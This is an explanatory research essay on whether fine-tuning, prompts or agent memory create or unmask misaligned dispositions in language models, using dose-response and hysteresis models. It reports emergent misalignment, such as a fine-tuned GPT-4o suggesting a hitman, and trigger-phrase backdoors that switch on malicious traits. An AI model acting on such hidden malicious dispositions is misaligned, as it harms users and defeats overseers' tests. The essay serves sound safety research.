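# Dose-response, hysteresis and reversibility as evidence of whether an AI disposition was created or unmasked

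## What it means for exposure to create or unmask an AI disposition

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can change in character after their developers release them. Further training, a long conversation or a file of saved notes may leave a model more hostile or more flattering than it was before. The exposure may have either created this tendency or unmasked one the model already had. Pharmacologists measure how much of a drug it takes to produce an effect and whether the effect wears off, and similar evidence about a model might show which of the two happened.

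Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment about it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a set of selected test questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The same training produced a rate of about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called *emergent misalignment*.

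The rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the group's original report found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* put the rate on the longer list at about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. The tendency that needs explaining appears in a minority of answers.

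Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for the vulnerabilities, for instance for teaching. Similar misalignment did not appear, so the code alone cannot explain the original result. The researchers suggest that the misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent. One referee took this control as evidence that fine-tuning in effect strengthens the motives that an answer implies. Another objected that a teaching request is a strong benign cue, which could suppress the misalignment without any such effect on motives. Betley and colleagues leave open whether the 6,000 examples of insecure code taught GPT-4o malice or released malice it already had.

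### Terms

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, whether or not the model is behaving that way now. *Exposure* is anything the model undergoes that might change it, and its forms differ in their lasting effects.

*Fine-tuning* continues training a finished model on a further, usually much smaller, set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds. Full fine-tuning may change all of them. With a *low-rank adapter*, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to a large table of weights W, so the model runs on W + BA. If the adapter is stored separately, removing it restores the original model exactly. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the choice of method affects how broad the resulting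 misalignment is.

*In-context examples* are examples of behaviour placed in the prompt. They do not change the model's weights, and they are gone when the conversation ends. *Agent memory* consists of notes that an AI agent, a model working through many steps with tools, saves and rereads in later sessions. These notes also leave the weights unchanged, but they last until someone deletes them. Results from one form of exposure may not carry over to another. Betley, Tan and colleagues report in their conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment* that they could not reproduce the effect with in-context examples, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) cites later work that did.

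The *dose* is the measured amount of exposure: the number of examples, the share of bad examples, the number of training steps, or the strength of *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. A *dose-response curve* plots the size of the behavioural shift against the dose. *Withdrawal* ends the exposure without training against its effect. This means clearing the text of a prompt or memory, or detaching an adapter. After full fine-tuning, it means only stopping the training, which leaves the altered weights in place. *Corrective training* is further training meant to reverse the shift. The *residual shift* is whatever part of the shift remains after withdrawal or corrective training. *Hysteresis* is the dependence of present behaviour on past exposure, so that behaviour does not return by the same path along which it shifted. For example,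 an iron bar can stay magnetised after the magnet is removed.

An exposure *creates* a disposition if it forms one the model did not already carry. It *unmasks*, or *elicits*, a disposition if the model already carried it and the exposure allowed it to show. It is hard to say what "carrying" a disposition means, and philosophers faced this problem long before language models existed.

### Masks, finks and mimics

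A glass on a shelf is fragile even when it is not breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts with the simplest account of such dispositions, on which an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. A series of unusual cases poses problems for this account.

A carefully packed glass will not break when struck, but most people would still call it fragile. The packing *masks* the disposition by blocking the process that leads from blow to breakage, while leaving the fragility in place. There is a close parallel in language models. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that diluting the bad data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but prompts that resembled the original training data still brought it out.

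A *fink*, by contrast, changes the disposition itself. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live when a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire gets a current and wrongly concludes that it was live beforehand. On a reverse cycle, the device makes a live wire dead whenever someone tests it. David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions*, considers a coloured disc that gives an observer a sensation of yellow when the two come together, and allows that the meeting might alter the dispositions of either one. An experimenter who fine-tunes a model to find out whether it already has a villainous disposition may be using a fink, since the fine-tuning can produce the disposition that the experimenter then detects.

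There are also *mimics*, which behave as if they had a disposition they lack. The encyclopedia's example is a styrofoam dish. The dish is not fragile, but somebody who hates the sound of styrofoam tears it apart whenever anything strikes it. Betley and colleagues found a similar case when they fine-tuned a base model, which has had no assistant training, on insecure code. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, such a model might list kind measures but include a command to delete every file on the computer. An automatic judge would usually score that answer as misaligned, though the model was only repeating its trained coding habit in a different context. The researchers therefore raised the threshold for coherent answers and checked by hand that the remaining cases went beyond insecure code.

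Lewis repaired the simple account by tying dispositions to an object's intrinsic properties. On his version, a thing is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to do M. For a language model, B would be some structure in the weights. An exposure then unmasks a disposition if the weights already contained a structure that would have produced the behaviour without some restraint, and the exposure only removed that restraint. It creates the disposition if it had to supply the structure.

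Packing is outside the glass it protects, whereas safety training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. Philosophers disagree on whether a mask or a fink can be internal in this way. Sungho Choi argues that an object is not fragile if it has an inner property that would destroy its brittle structure at the moment of impact, but several others reject this. If Choi is right, a safety-trained model has no harmful disposition, and removing the safety training would create one. The interpretation of an experiment should not depend on this dispute, so it is better to ask what structure was in the weights before the exposure and what the exposure added.

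Ryan Wasserman and David Manley's account, also in the encyclopedia, is the easiest to turn into a measurement. They hold that a thing is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the fully specified cases of C. On this account, dispositions come in degrees, and the rate of misaligned answers over a wide range of prompts gives a rough estimate of how strong a disposition is. If the prompts leave out the situations in which a masked disposition shows, the estimate will be too low.

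A disposition can be both created and masked, because creation concerns a model's history and masking concerns its present state. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) deliberately built examples of this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* by fine-tuning models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers to prompts without it. The bad traits stayed near their original level until the trigger appeared, then rose sharply. Su and colleagues regard the underlying character as acquired in fine-tuning, but their results do not settle that, since a model with the character already in its repertoire could have learned to attach it to the trigger and would behave the same way.

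### Why a model might carry characters it does not show

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the main reason to expect hidden characters. On this account, a model learns in *pre-training* to predict the next words of an enormous body of text. To predict a novel or a forum quarrel well, it must represent the people in it, with their aims and habits, so it learns to simulate a large cast of characters, or *personas*. *Post-training*, which turns the predictor into a product, then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. The model can also simulate *latent personas*, characters that it does not show by default.

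*The persona selection model* formally describes training as evidence about the Assistant's character. Pre-training leaves a distribution over possible characters. Each training example, with input x and answer y, then raises the weight of the characters who would have answered x with y and lowers the weight of the rest. If the updating followed Bayes' rule exactly, a character's new weight would be proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that it gives y in reply to x. Unexplained vulnerabilities are better evidence of a malicious or sarcastic assistant than of a competent and honest one. Vulnerabilities that the user requested suggest nothing worse than obedience, which fits the educational control.

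If training were strict updating of this kind, it could only ever unmask, because a character with no weight at the start would have none at the end, however many examples arrived. Marks and colleagues think this view is somewhat too strong. They say researchers understand very poorly how far post-training merely elicits what is already there, and they cite evidence on both sides. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appear to gain abilities from scratch. Post-trained models also have some internal features that their pre-trained versions lack, though in one study these were less than 1% of features. Reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are. It also remains open whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI assistant does.

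The direct evidence for reuse is still considerable. Marks and colleagues cite work on GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that researchers can steer to strengthen or weaken emergent misalignment. The feature also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text.

A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so a model that stayed good-natured after learning to write it would also have seemed to support the theory. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberate, with holes inserted for no apparent reason. The high base rate of careless programmers also matters less when there are thousands of examples. If a malicious character were just 1% more likely than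 a careless one to write each of 6,000 examples, and each counted as independent evidence, the odds would shift towards the malicious character by a factor of about 10^26. But that calculation predicts that the model would act maliciously almost all the time, whereas GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to selected questions only 20% of the time. The account has to add either that malicious characters behave well most of the time or that training falls well short of ideal updating. It therefore remains partly open to the complaint that it explains results after the fact.

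### Between created and unmasked

A model's ability to represent a character differs from a disposition to act as that character, just as an actor can play Iago without being inclined to ruin marriages. Much confusion comes from taking evidence of the ability as evidence of the disposition. In the slides by Betley and colleagues, a base model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the chat format labelled its turns as an assistant's, but under 6% of the time when the format labelled them "User_2". The change of label made a tenfold difference to how often the model gave misaligned answers, though it can hardly have affected whether the model was able to give them.

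Once we separate the ability from the tendency, several histories are neither pure creation nor pure unmasking. For example, an existing representation may become a new default. Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, come closest to showing this. Nadaf had the original model read the same answers under two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected how the prompt described the speaker. That difference lay mostly in a few directions, which were much the same across four unrelated subject areas. Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of answers misaligned. Blocking those directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, which otherwise gave no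 misaligned answers, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

So the model could already represent a reckless speaker before the harmful training, but it showed no habit of answering as one. Nadaf acknowledges several limits to this result. Blocking the directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the training was meant to instil, so it may have removed the capacity to portray any bad character. The directions also come from a single model that had already been through post-training, so it is unclear whether they originated in pre-training or whether the result holds for other models.

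In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced the internal features behind emergent misalignment to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. Apparently the model could already represent a villain but had not been trained to answer users as one.

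Exposure may also strengthen a weak tendency. A behavior that never appears in a few hundred answers could still occur once in ten thousand, and a referee remarked that GPT-4o sometimes gives misaligned answers, though at a low rate, even without the insecure code. If exposure raises such a tendency to one answer in five, the model already had the disposition in Manley and Wasserman's graded sense, but most of its present strength is new.

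Or training may combine existing elements in a way that no pre-training text did. Marks and colleagues give a harmless example. No character in the pre-training text knows the syntax Anthropic's models use to call software tools, so post-training teaches the model that the Assistant knows it. A harmful character could arise in the same way, from a familiar temperament and a newly learned method.

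Costa and Vicente describe damage to the model's repertoire of characters. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire in the voices of 100 different personas. GPT-4o chose the extreme ends of the scale in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Answers to the same question in the same voice also became less stable. General knowledge showed no detectable loss, so Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning partly breaks down the mechanism that keeps characters distinct. However, harmless fine-tuning also caused a good part of the instability. They present the breakdown as one aspect of emergent misalignment, and it can occur together with a switch of character.

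### The proposal under test

A simple proposal for inferring a disposition's origin from behaviour covers only some of the possible cases. Under this proposal, exposure unmasked a latent persona if the behaviour jumps at a small dose and reverts when the exposure ends, and it created a new disposition if the shift grows gradually with the dose and survives corrective training. The rationale is that selecting an existing character should take few examples and be just as easy to reverse, whereas building one through training should take many examples and have more lasting effects. The proposal does not classify a jump that persists or a gradual shift that reverses, and formal models of jumps and hysteresis allow both.

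Whether fine-tuning created or unmasked a disposition determines where a developer should look for the fault. If fine-tuning created it, the fault is in the fine-tuning data, and whoever chose the data can replace them and retrain from the earlier model. If fine-tuning unmasked it, the fault is in the pre-training text or in post-training that left the character easy to elicit, and a different, harmless dataset may also unmask it. A repair that only masks the behaviour again would pass the usual tests but fail in deployment.

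Developers can be confident that exposure unmasked a disposition and still not know which earlier stage of training to repair. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training text differed in how it portrayed AI. Some were much less misaligned than others to begin with. After fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four became misaligned, including the one whose text contained extra examples of well-behaved AI. Better portrayals of AI improved the default character but did not remove other characters the models could adopt. If Vetter and colleagues are right that the relevant features come from stories about villainy in general, a developer would have to cut a lot of ordinary fiction to remove them at the source.

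## What each reading predicts about dose, withdrawal and reversal

The simple proposal's predictions depend on assumptions about how much a single example counts, where the AI stores the change, and whether the new behaviour helps sustain itself, as well as on whether the disposition was unmasked or created. Three small models make these assumptions explicit. Their numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular AI system.

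### Model 1: selection by evidence

*Log-odds* are a convenient scale for the view of Marks and colleagues that training examples are evidence about a character, because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The log-odds of a behaviour are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence, so 0 means even chances and −6 means odds of about 1 to 400. Suppose a model starts at −6 for answering as a reckless character, and each bad example in its prompt adds 0.06. After n examples,

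log-odds = −6 + 0.06n.

The probability of a reckless answer is then about 0.25% with no examples, 5% with 50, 50% with 100 and 95% with 150. Each example raises the odds by the same 6%, but the first 50 add less than five percentage points to the probability and the next 50 add 45. The S-shaped curve can look like a jump even though nothing sudden happens inside the model.

The curve's steepness depends on how strong the evidence from each example is. Here the rise from 5% to 95% takes about 98 examples. If each example added 0.6 to the log-odds, it would take about 10, and if each added 0.006, it would take nearly 1,000. The character is present from the start in all three cases. Its initial likelihood affects when the rise happens but not how steep it is. Starting at −12 moves the halfway point from 100 examples to 200, and the rise still takes 98. So selection predicts a graded curve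 when individual examples are weak evidence, and a late rise does not show that the character was missing at the outset.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive a fuller version of the formula, which also fits the behaviour of real models closely. For N examples in the prompt and steering of strength m, it gives

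log-odds = b + γN^(1−α) + am.

Here b is the starting value, γ the weight of the evidence, a the effect of steering, and α a discount that makes later examples count for less. With b = −6, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the halfway point stays at 100 examples, but the rise from 5% to 95% now runs from about 26 examples to about 222. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, so it acts like a change in the starting value. Steering worth 3 units would lower the halfway point to 25 examples in this version and 50 in the straight-line version. A model that someone has already pushed part of the way towards the behavior can therefore flip at a dose that would barely affect the original model.

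Removing bad examples from the prompt moves the model back down the same dose-response curve. With 150 bad examples, the model gives reckless answers 95% of the time. Deleting 50 of them lowers the rate to 50%, the same rate as at 100 examples on the way up. This is what "reversibility" means in the simple proposal.

After fine-tuning, there are no examples in the prompt to delete. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can in effect add a fixed vector to the model's internal activity every time the model runs. If that vector lies along a direction that already represents an evil persona, the training amounts to permanent steering. In Model 1, steering worth 6 units would make the model give reckless answers half of the time with an empty prompt, for as long as the weights stayed the same. The shift would outlast the training even though the persona existed before it.

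Corrective training would then have to supply evidence in the other direction. Suppose each good example subtracts 0.06 from the log-odds of a reckless answer. The model gives reckless answers 99.75% of the time after 200 bad examples and more than 99.99% of the time after 300, a difference that a behavioural test could hardly detect. But returning the model to even odds would take 100 good examples in the first case and 200 in the second. A shift that survives a fixed amount of corrective training may therefore reflect only a large dose.

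### Model 2: slow accumulation

The second model describes a trait that builds up with exposure and fades at a set rate:

dx/dt = gu − kx.

The trait's strength, x, ranges from 0 to 100. The dose u is 1 for full exposure and 0 for none, g is the growth per step, and k is the fraction that fades per step. With g = 1 and k = 0.01, constant full exposure brings the trait to 39 after 50 steps, 63 after 100 and 78 after 150. If exposure ends at step 100, the trait loses half its strength every 69 steps, so 23 points remain at step 200.

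With k = 0, the trait would instead reach 100 after 100 steps and never fade. With k = 0.1, it would level off at 10 and lose half its strength in seven steps. The trait rises gradually in all three cases, and how long it lasts depends only on the decay rate.

In a language model, k depends on where the change is stored. It is zero for an agent's saved notes until someone deletes them, and for a fine-tuned model until someone trains it further, which may overwrite the earlier training. In a long conversation, the opening is lost once the text exceeds what the model can read at one time. We should therefore expect almost any change to persist after fine-tuning, whatever its origin. The variable x could stand for a new habit, the strengthening of an old tendency, or the weakening of a restraint.

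### Model 3: two stable states

Some systems can rest in either of two conditions under exactly the same circumstances. *Dynamic bistable switches enhance robustness and accuracy of cell cycle transitions*, a study of cell division, compares such a system to a ball on hilly ground, which comes to rest in one valley or another depending on where it began. A standard equation for this, which *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis* (2026) uses as a test case, is

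dx/dt = x − x³ + u.

Negative x stands for normal behaviour, positive x for misaligned behaviour, and u for the push from the exposure. With no push, the valleys are at −1 and +1, with a ridge between them at 0. As the push drives the state up from −1, the pull back towards the valley grows to a peak of 2/√27, or about 0.385, and a push stronger than that overcomes it.

Raising u from 0 to 0.38 moves x only from −1 to −0.63. At 0.39, the valley where x started has disappeared, and x jumps to about 1.16. When u returns to 0, x settles at +1 and the behaviour stays misaligned. It flips back only when u falls below about −0.385, so recovery requires a push in the opposite direction. Both valleys were there from the start, so this is a case of unmasking, even though the shift is abrupt and persistent.

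Whether a change persists after its cause is withdrawn depends on which states are stable without that cause. *Designing an irreversible metabolic switch for scalable induction of microbial chemical production* is about genetic circuits that a chemical inducer switches on in microbes. Such a circuit can stay on after the inducer is gone only if it has more than one stable state without any inducer. A mathematical analysis ruled this out for the simpler circuits, so the researchers proposed adding a second regulator, so that the two suppress each other.

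Subtracting 0.5 from the right-hand side of Model 3 makes it equivalent to the simpler circuits. Only the normal state then exists at zero push. The behaviour flips to misaligned when the push, u, rises above 0.885 and flips back when u drops below 0.115, before the exposure has ended. Comparing behaviour only before exposure and after withdrawal would therefore show a complete recovery but not the hysteresis.

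This is a problem for the simple proposal because, if the exposure acts only as a temporary push, a shift that remains at zero push shows that the second state was already available, which is evidence of unmasking. That inference can fail for training, which may reshape the terrain itself. Training might, for instance, remove the 0.5 that kept the misaligned valley from existing, and the model would then stay in a state that training had created.

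Two stable states require feedback that sustains the behaviour, and a language model's own output could provide it. Malicious answers stay in the conversation as further evidence for a malicious character, even after someone deletes the examples that first produced them. Hostile notes that an agent saves and rereads could have the same effect.

*Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) shows that a system can pass a tipping point and still recover if the overshoot is small and brief. In Model 3, starting from −1, a push of 0.395 must last about 22 time units to carry the state over the ridge at 0, while a push of 0.485 needs only about 5.5. Strength and duration both matter, so an experimenter who records only the number of training steps, or only the share of bad data, may put the threshold in the wrong place.

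### True hysteresis and slow decay

A difference between the outward and return paths does not prove that there are two stable states, because Model 2 has a single resting point for any dose and still produces a loop if the dose changes quickly. Suppose the dose rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 200 steps and falls again over the next 200, with k = 0.01 as before. At a dose of 0.5 the trait is at 18 on the way up and 66 on the way down, because it takes time to grow and fade. If the rise and fall each take 10,000 steps, the readings are 49 and 51. In Model 3 the gap remains however slowly the push changes. After a flip, the state at zero push is +1 instead of −1. Many authors use the word "hysteresis" only for a loop that remains when the sweep is slow.

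Ecologists have encountered this ambiguity. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* reports an experiment on aquatic communities in which reducing gas exchange with the air made the return path differ more from the outward one. The communities still changed continuously rather than jumping between two states, and the researchers attribute the difference between the paths to other mechanisms. In the plant communities simulated in *Community assembly*, low mortality made communities more likely to stay different for a long time without having reached separate stable states.

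*Critical transitions in rainfall manipulation experiments on grasslands* proposes separate tests for hysteresis and for failure to recover. To test for hysteresis, researchers would reduce the water a little each growing season until plant growth collapsed, then restore it just as gradually and compare the two paths.

A fine-tuned model does not change with time alone, so the closest equivalent to waiting is further training on harmless data unrelated to the shift. If the remaining shift keeps shrinking during this training, it looks like slow decay, but if the behavior levels off well above its original rate, that is better evidence of a second stable state. A short run cannot distinguish a plateau from a very slow decline.

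### Activating a persona or weakening its restraint

The log-odds in Model 1 compare a reckless character with its rivals, chiefly the helpful Assistant. Exposure can raise them from −6 to 0 either by strengthening the reckless character by 6 units or by weakening the Assistant by 6. The dose-response curve would look the same in both cases, but they suggest different repairs.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the OpenAI paper behind the "toxic persona" finding, provides evidence for the strengthening route. It reports that narrow bad data activated several features of misaligned characters. Vetter and colleagues found such features in open models too. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature associated with "evil" or "uncensored" characters made 62% of answers misaligned, although the model had been fine-tuned only on harmless data. Fine-tuning on bad data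 never raised the rate above 35%.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 blog post, examines the other route. The research used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features (about two million in this case), to compare activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Among the 1,000 features that weakened most, several of the most important were associated with answering questions or giving advice. The feature that weakened most was especially active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Artificially restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model tested, and the answers stayed coherent.

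However, suppressing these helpful-assistant features in the original model usually had only a limited effect. If they alone had been suppressing a malicious character, it should have appeared when they were suppressed. OpenAI therefore calls them protective, and calls the misaligned persona features active drivers because steering with those can both increase and reduce misalignment. The experiment steered one feature at a time, so other protective features may have compensated for the suppressed one. The success of the repair doesn't show what caused the misalignment either, because a strong push towards the Assistant might override misalignment of any origin.

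In four open models, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened those for refusal and assistant identity. Restoring an assistant-role feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cut misalignment from 22.92% to 1.67%. But the features that most readily produced misalignment were not always good at removing it. In Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest of them failed to repair models across the different kinds of bad advice used in fine-tuning. Reversing a shift may therefore require identifying the features through which the particular training caused it.

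The restraint may also be weak in itself. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that language models are "elastic": aligned models quickly return towards their pre-training behaviour when further training opposes their alignment. In one experiment, training a model back to an earlier stage of fine-tuning gave a lower training loss (a closer fit to the examples) than training it forward to a later stage. The paper suggests that pre-training influences the model more because it uses far more text than alignment does.

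*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises the elasticity theory as predicting that models with more alignment training behave better at first but deteriorate faster on harmful data. Model 1 suggests that these models would need more harmful data to deteriorate. If extra alignment training lowered the starting log-odds from −6 to −9, the halfway dose would rise from 100 examples to 150. An experimenter could test the two accounts by varying the amount of alignment training before the exposure. Elasticity alone could explain why a model becomes less like an assistant, but not why it becomes malicious.

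### The four combinations

Newly created mechanisms can also appear abruptly. In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones until, after much more training, it suddenly gets them right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition between two circuits, or internal mechanisms. A circuit that memorises forms quickly, while one that generalises forms slowly but needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. Because training penalises large weights, the network eventually comes to rely on the general circuit.

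Memorising requires larger weights with each additional example, while the general circuit does not, so training favours the general circuit above a critical dataset size. When Varma and colleagues continued training on a dataset well below that size, the network returned to memorising and again failed on new examples. They call this *ungrokking*. Removing old examples is enough to cause it, without adding opposing ones. These experiments concern a skill rather than a character, but they show that a circuit built from scratch by training can have an effect that appears and disappears abruptly.

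| Behavioural pattern | A way unmasking could produce it | A way creation could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt and reversible | A few telling examples in a prompt select an existing character, and deleting them restores the original odds (Model 1). | Training builds a circuit that takes over suddenly, then loses out when training continues on far fewer examples (ungrokking). |
| Abrupt and persistent | A temporary push moves the model into a second stable state that was already available (Model 3). | Training forms a new circuit or a new stable state, which takes over suddenly and stays (grokking, or Model 3 with altered terrain). |
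| Graded and reversible | Many weak examples in a prompt slowly raise the odds of an existing character, until someone deletes them (Model 1). | A new habit builds up gradually, and later training overwrites it or someone detaches the adapter that holds it (Model 2). |
| Graded and persistent | Fine-tuning gradually wears down a restraint on an existing character, and the weights keep the result. | A new habit accumulates in the weights, and no later training overwrites it (Model 2 with k near zero). |

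Every pattern has at least one explanation of each kind, so the pattern alone cannot identify the origin, but further experiments can narrow the choice. For an abrupt and persistent shift, an experimenter could apply a temporary push, such as steering, to an untouched copy of the model without training it. If the copy stayed misaligned in the same conversation after the push stopped, the misaligned state would not have required training. If it reverted, the result would be less informative, because the push might have been too weak or too short.

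### Parkinsonism after the drug is gone

Doctors face a similar problem and usually draw the opposite conclusion from persistence. Drugs that block dopamine receptors, including many antipsychotics, can cause *parkinsonism*, the slowness, stiffness and tremor typical of Parkinson's disease. According to De Faria Sousa and Espinosa (2025), in *Drug-Induced Parkinsonism*, about 85–90% of patients recover fully after stopping the drug, usually within six to twelve months. If symptoms last longer, doctors suspect that the drug unmasked Parkinson's disease or caused an injury. Shuaib, Rajput and colleagues (2015), in *Neuroleptic‐induced Parkinsonism*, note that doctors also take worsening after withdrawal, or relapse after recovery, as a sign of hidden disease.

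Parkinson's disease destroys the nerve cells that supply dopamine, but symptoms appear only after a heavy loss, estimated at 65–80% in autopsy studies. Someone with a smaller loss may have no symptoms until a drug blocks the receptors that receive the remaining dopamine. The block ends when the drug leaves the body, so symptoms that continue after that must have another cause, and a disease already under way is an obvious candidate.

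Fine-tuning does not wash out as a drug does, so a disposition that persists after training gives no reason to look for an older cause. Examples in a prompt are closer to the drug, because clearing the prompt removes them entirely, and any shift that remained would need a separate explanation. Parkinson's disease also differs from a latent persona in that it advances by itself, whereas the persona, as far as anyone knows, stays inactive until something selects it. The simple proposal therefore predicts that an unmasked persona will recede when the exposure ends, while a neurologist expects unmasked disease to remain.

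Clinical evidence shows that neither the persistence of symptoms nor recovery from them settles whether a drug created a condition or unmasked it. Shuaib and colleagues examined the brains of seven patients with drug-induced parkinsonism. Two had recovered completely within about two weeks of stopping their drugs, yet both brains contained Lewy bodies, the protein clumps characteristic of Parkinson's disease. Both men died within about two months of recovering, so it is unknown whether their symptoms would have returned. Their cases show that a hidden condition can be present even when its apparent effects reverse quickly.

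Persistence is just as ambiguous. In *Persistent Drug-Induced Parkinsonism in Patients with Normal Dopamine Transporter Imaging*, Hong, Sunwoo and colleagues (2016) reviewed 50 patients whose scans showed no visible loss of dopamine transporters, molecules that indicate the condition of the dopamine-supplying cells. Forty-one recovered completely within 12 months. The other nine had transporter readings in the affected areas about 11–14% lower than those of the patients who recovered, though still within the normal range. Eight of the nine remained stable for more than two years, which is unusual for Parkinson's disease. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether the drugs had caused permanent damage or unmasked a very mild and stable disease.

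Shin (2026), in *Redefining drug-induced tremor*, concludes that persistence alone cannot distinguish lasting drug-induced parkinsonism from unmasked disease. Symptoms that keep worsening after withdrawal are better evidence of unmasking, as is an abnormal dopamine transporter scan. The scan helps because it examines the cells that supply dopamine, while the drug mainly acts on the receptors that receive it. But *Dopaminergic Radiopharmaceutical Imaging in Parkinsonian Syndromes* warns that a normal scan does not guarantee recovery.

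For a language model, the closest equivalent to the scan is examining the weights for the relevant structure, as in Nadaf's work on reckless and careful speakers. A developer can also keep an exact copy of the model from before the exposure, whereas a neurologist rarely has a scan from before the patient took the drug.

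## How to measure dose and response without producing a false jump

The simple proposal treats a jump at a small dose as a sign of a latent persona. Before interpreting such a jump, experimenters need to rule out that the measurement produced it. The dose axis, response scale, dose spacing and number of training runs can each make a smooth change look abrupt, and averaging can hide an abrupt one. Experimenters make most of these choices before they see any data.

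### Choosing a dose axis

| Dose axis | What stays constant | What changes along with the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples in the prompt | The weights | The length of the prompt |
| Share of bad data in a dataset of fixed size | The number of examples and training steps | The number of good examples, which falls |
| Training steps within one run | The dataset | The learning rate, and how much of the data the model has seen |
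| Steering strength | The weights and the prompt | The fluency of the answers, at high strengths |

If the dataset size is fixed, every model gets the same amount of training, but each added bad example replaces a good one, so the curve reflects both changes. An experimenter can avoid this by training only on bad examples and varying their number, but then the number of training steps usually varies too.

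Counting examples also treats them as interchangeable. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of about 45% after training on bad career advice. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Examples also differ in length. Nadaf matched datasets by number of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of examples, because the average code example had 108 tokens and the average financial one had 44. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a seemingly instant return to good behaviour depended on minor properties of the training data.

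Training steps are a convenient measure of dose because a single run gives a whole curve. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, saved about eight copies of each model during one pass through 5,400 coding examples. But the points on the curve are not independent, since each copy carries the effects of earlier training in the run. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also usually falls during training, so a copy saved halfway through a 400-step run differs from the final model of a 200-step run. Training loss, which is lower when the model fits the data more closely, could also measure dose. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rose logarithmically as this loss fell. In some runs the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, which would crowd much of the training into a narrow part of the axis.

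Steering allows very fine control of the dose, but only over a limited range. Nadaf's steered model gave misaligned answers 45.4% of the time at the highest usable strength, where 98.1% of answers were coherent. At the next strength up, only 4.7% of answers were coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned. Because the scoring rule counts only coherent answers as misaligned, the measured rate fell to 5.4%, which looked like a reversal even though the model had not recovered.

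Doses on different axes have no common unit, so "5% of the data", "step 20" and "strength 0.3" cannot be ranked by size. Even two steering strengths are comparable only if the added vectors and the layers are the same. Bigelow and colleagues could convert steering into prompt examples because they fitted both to the same behaviour in the same model. Their formula predicted how many examples would give the behaviour even odds at each steering strength, and the predictions correlated with the observed numbers at 0.97. The conversion holds only for that model, behaviour and steering vector, and there is no established equivalent for fine-tuning.

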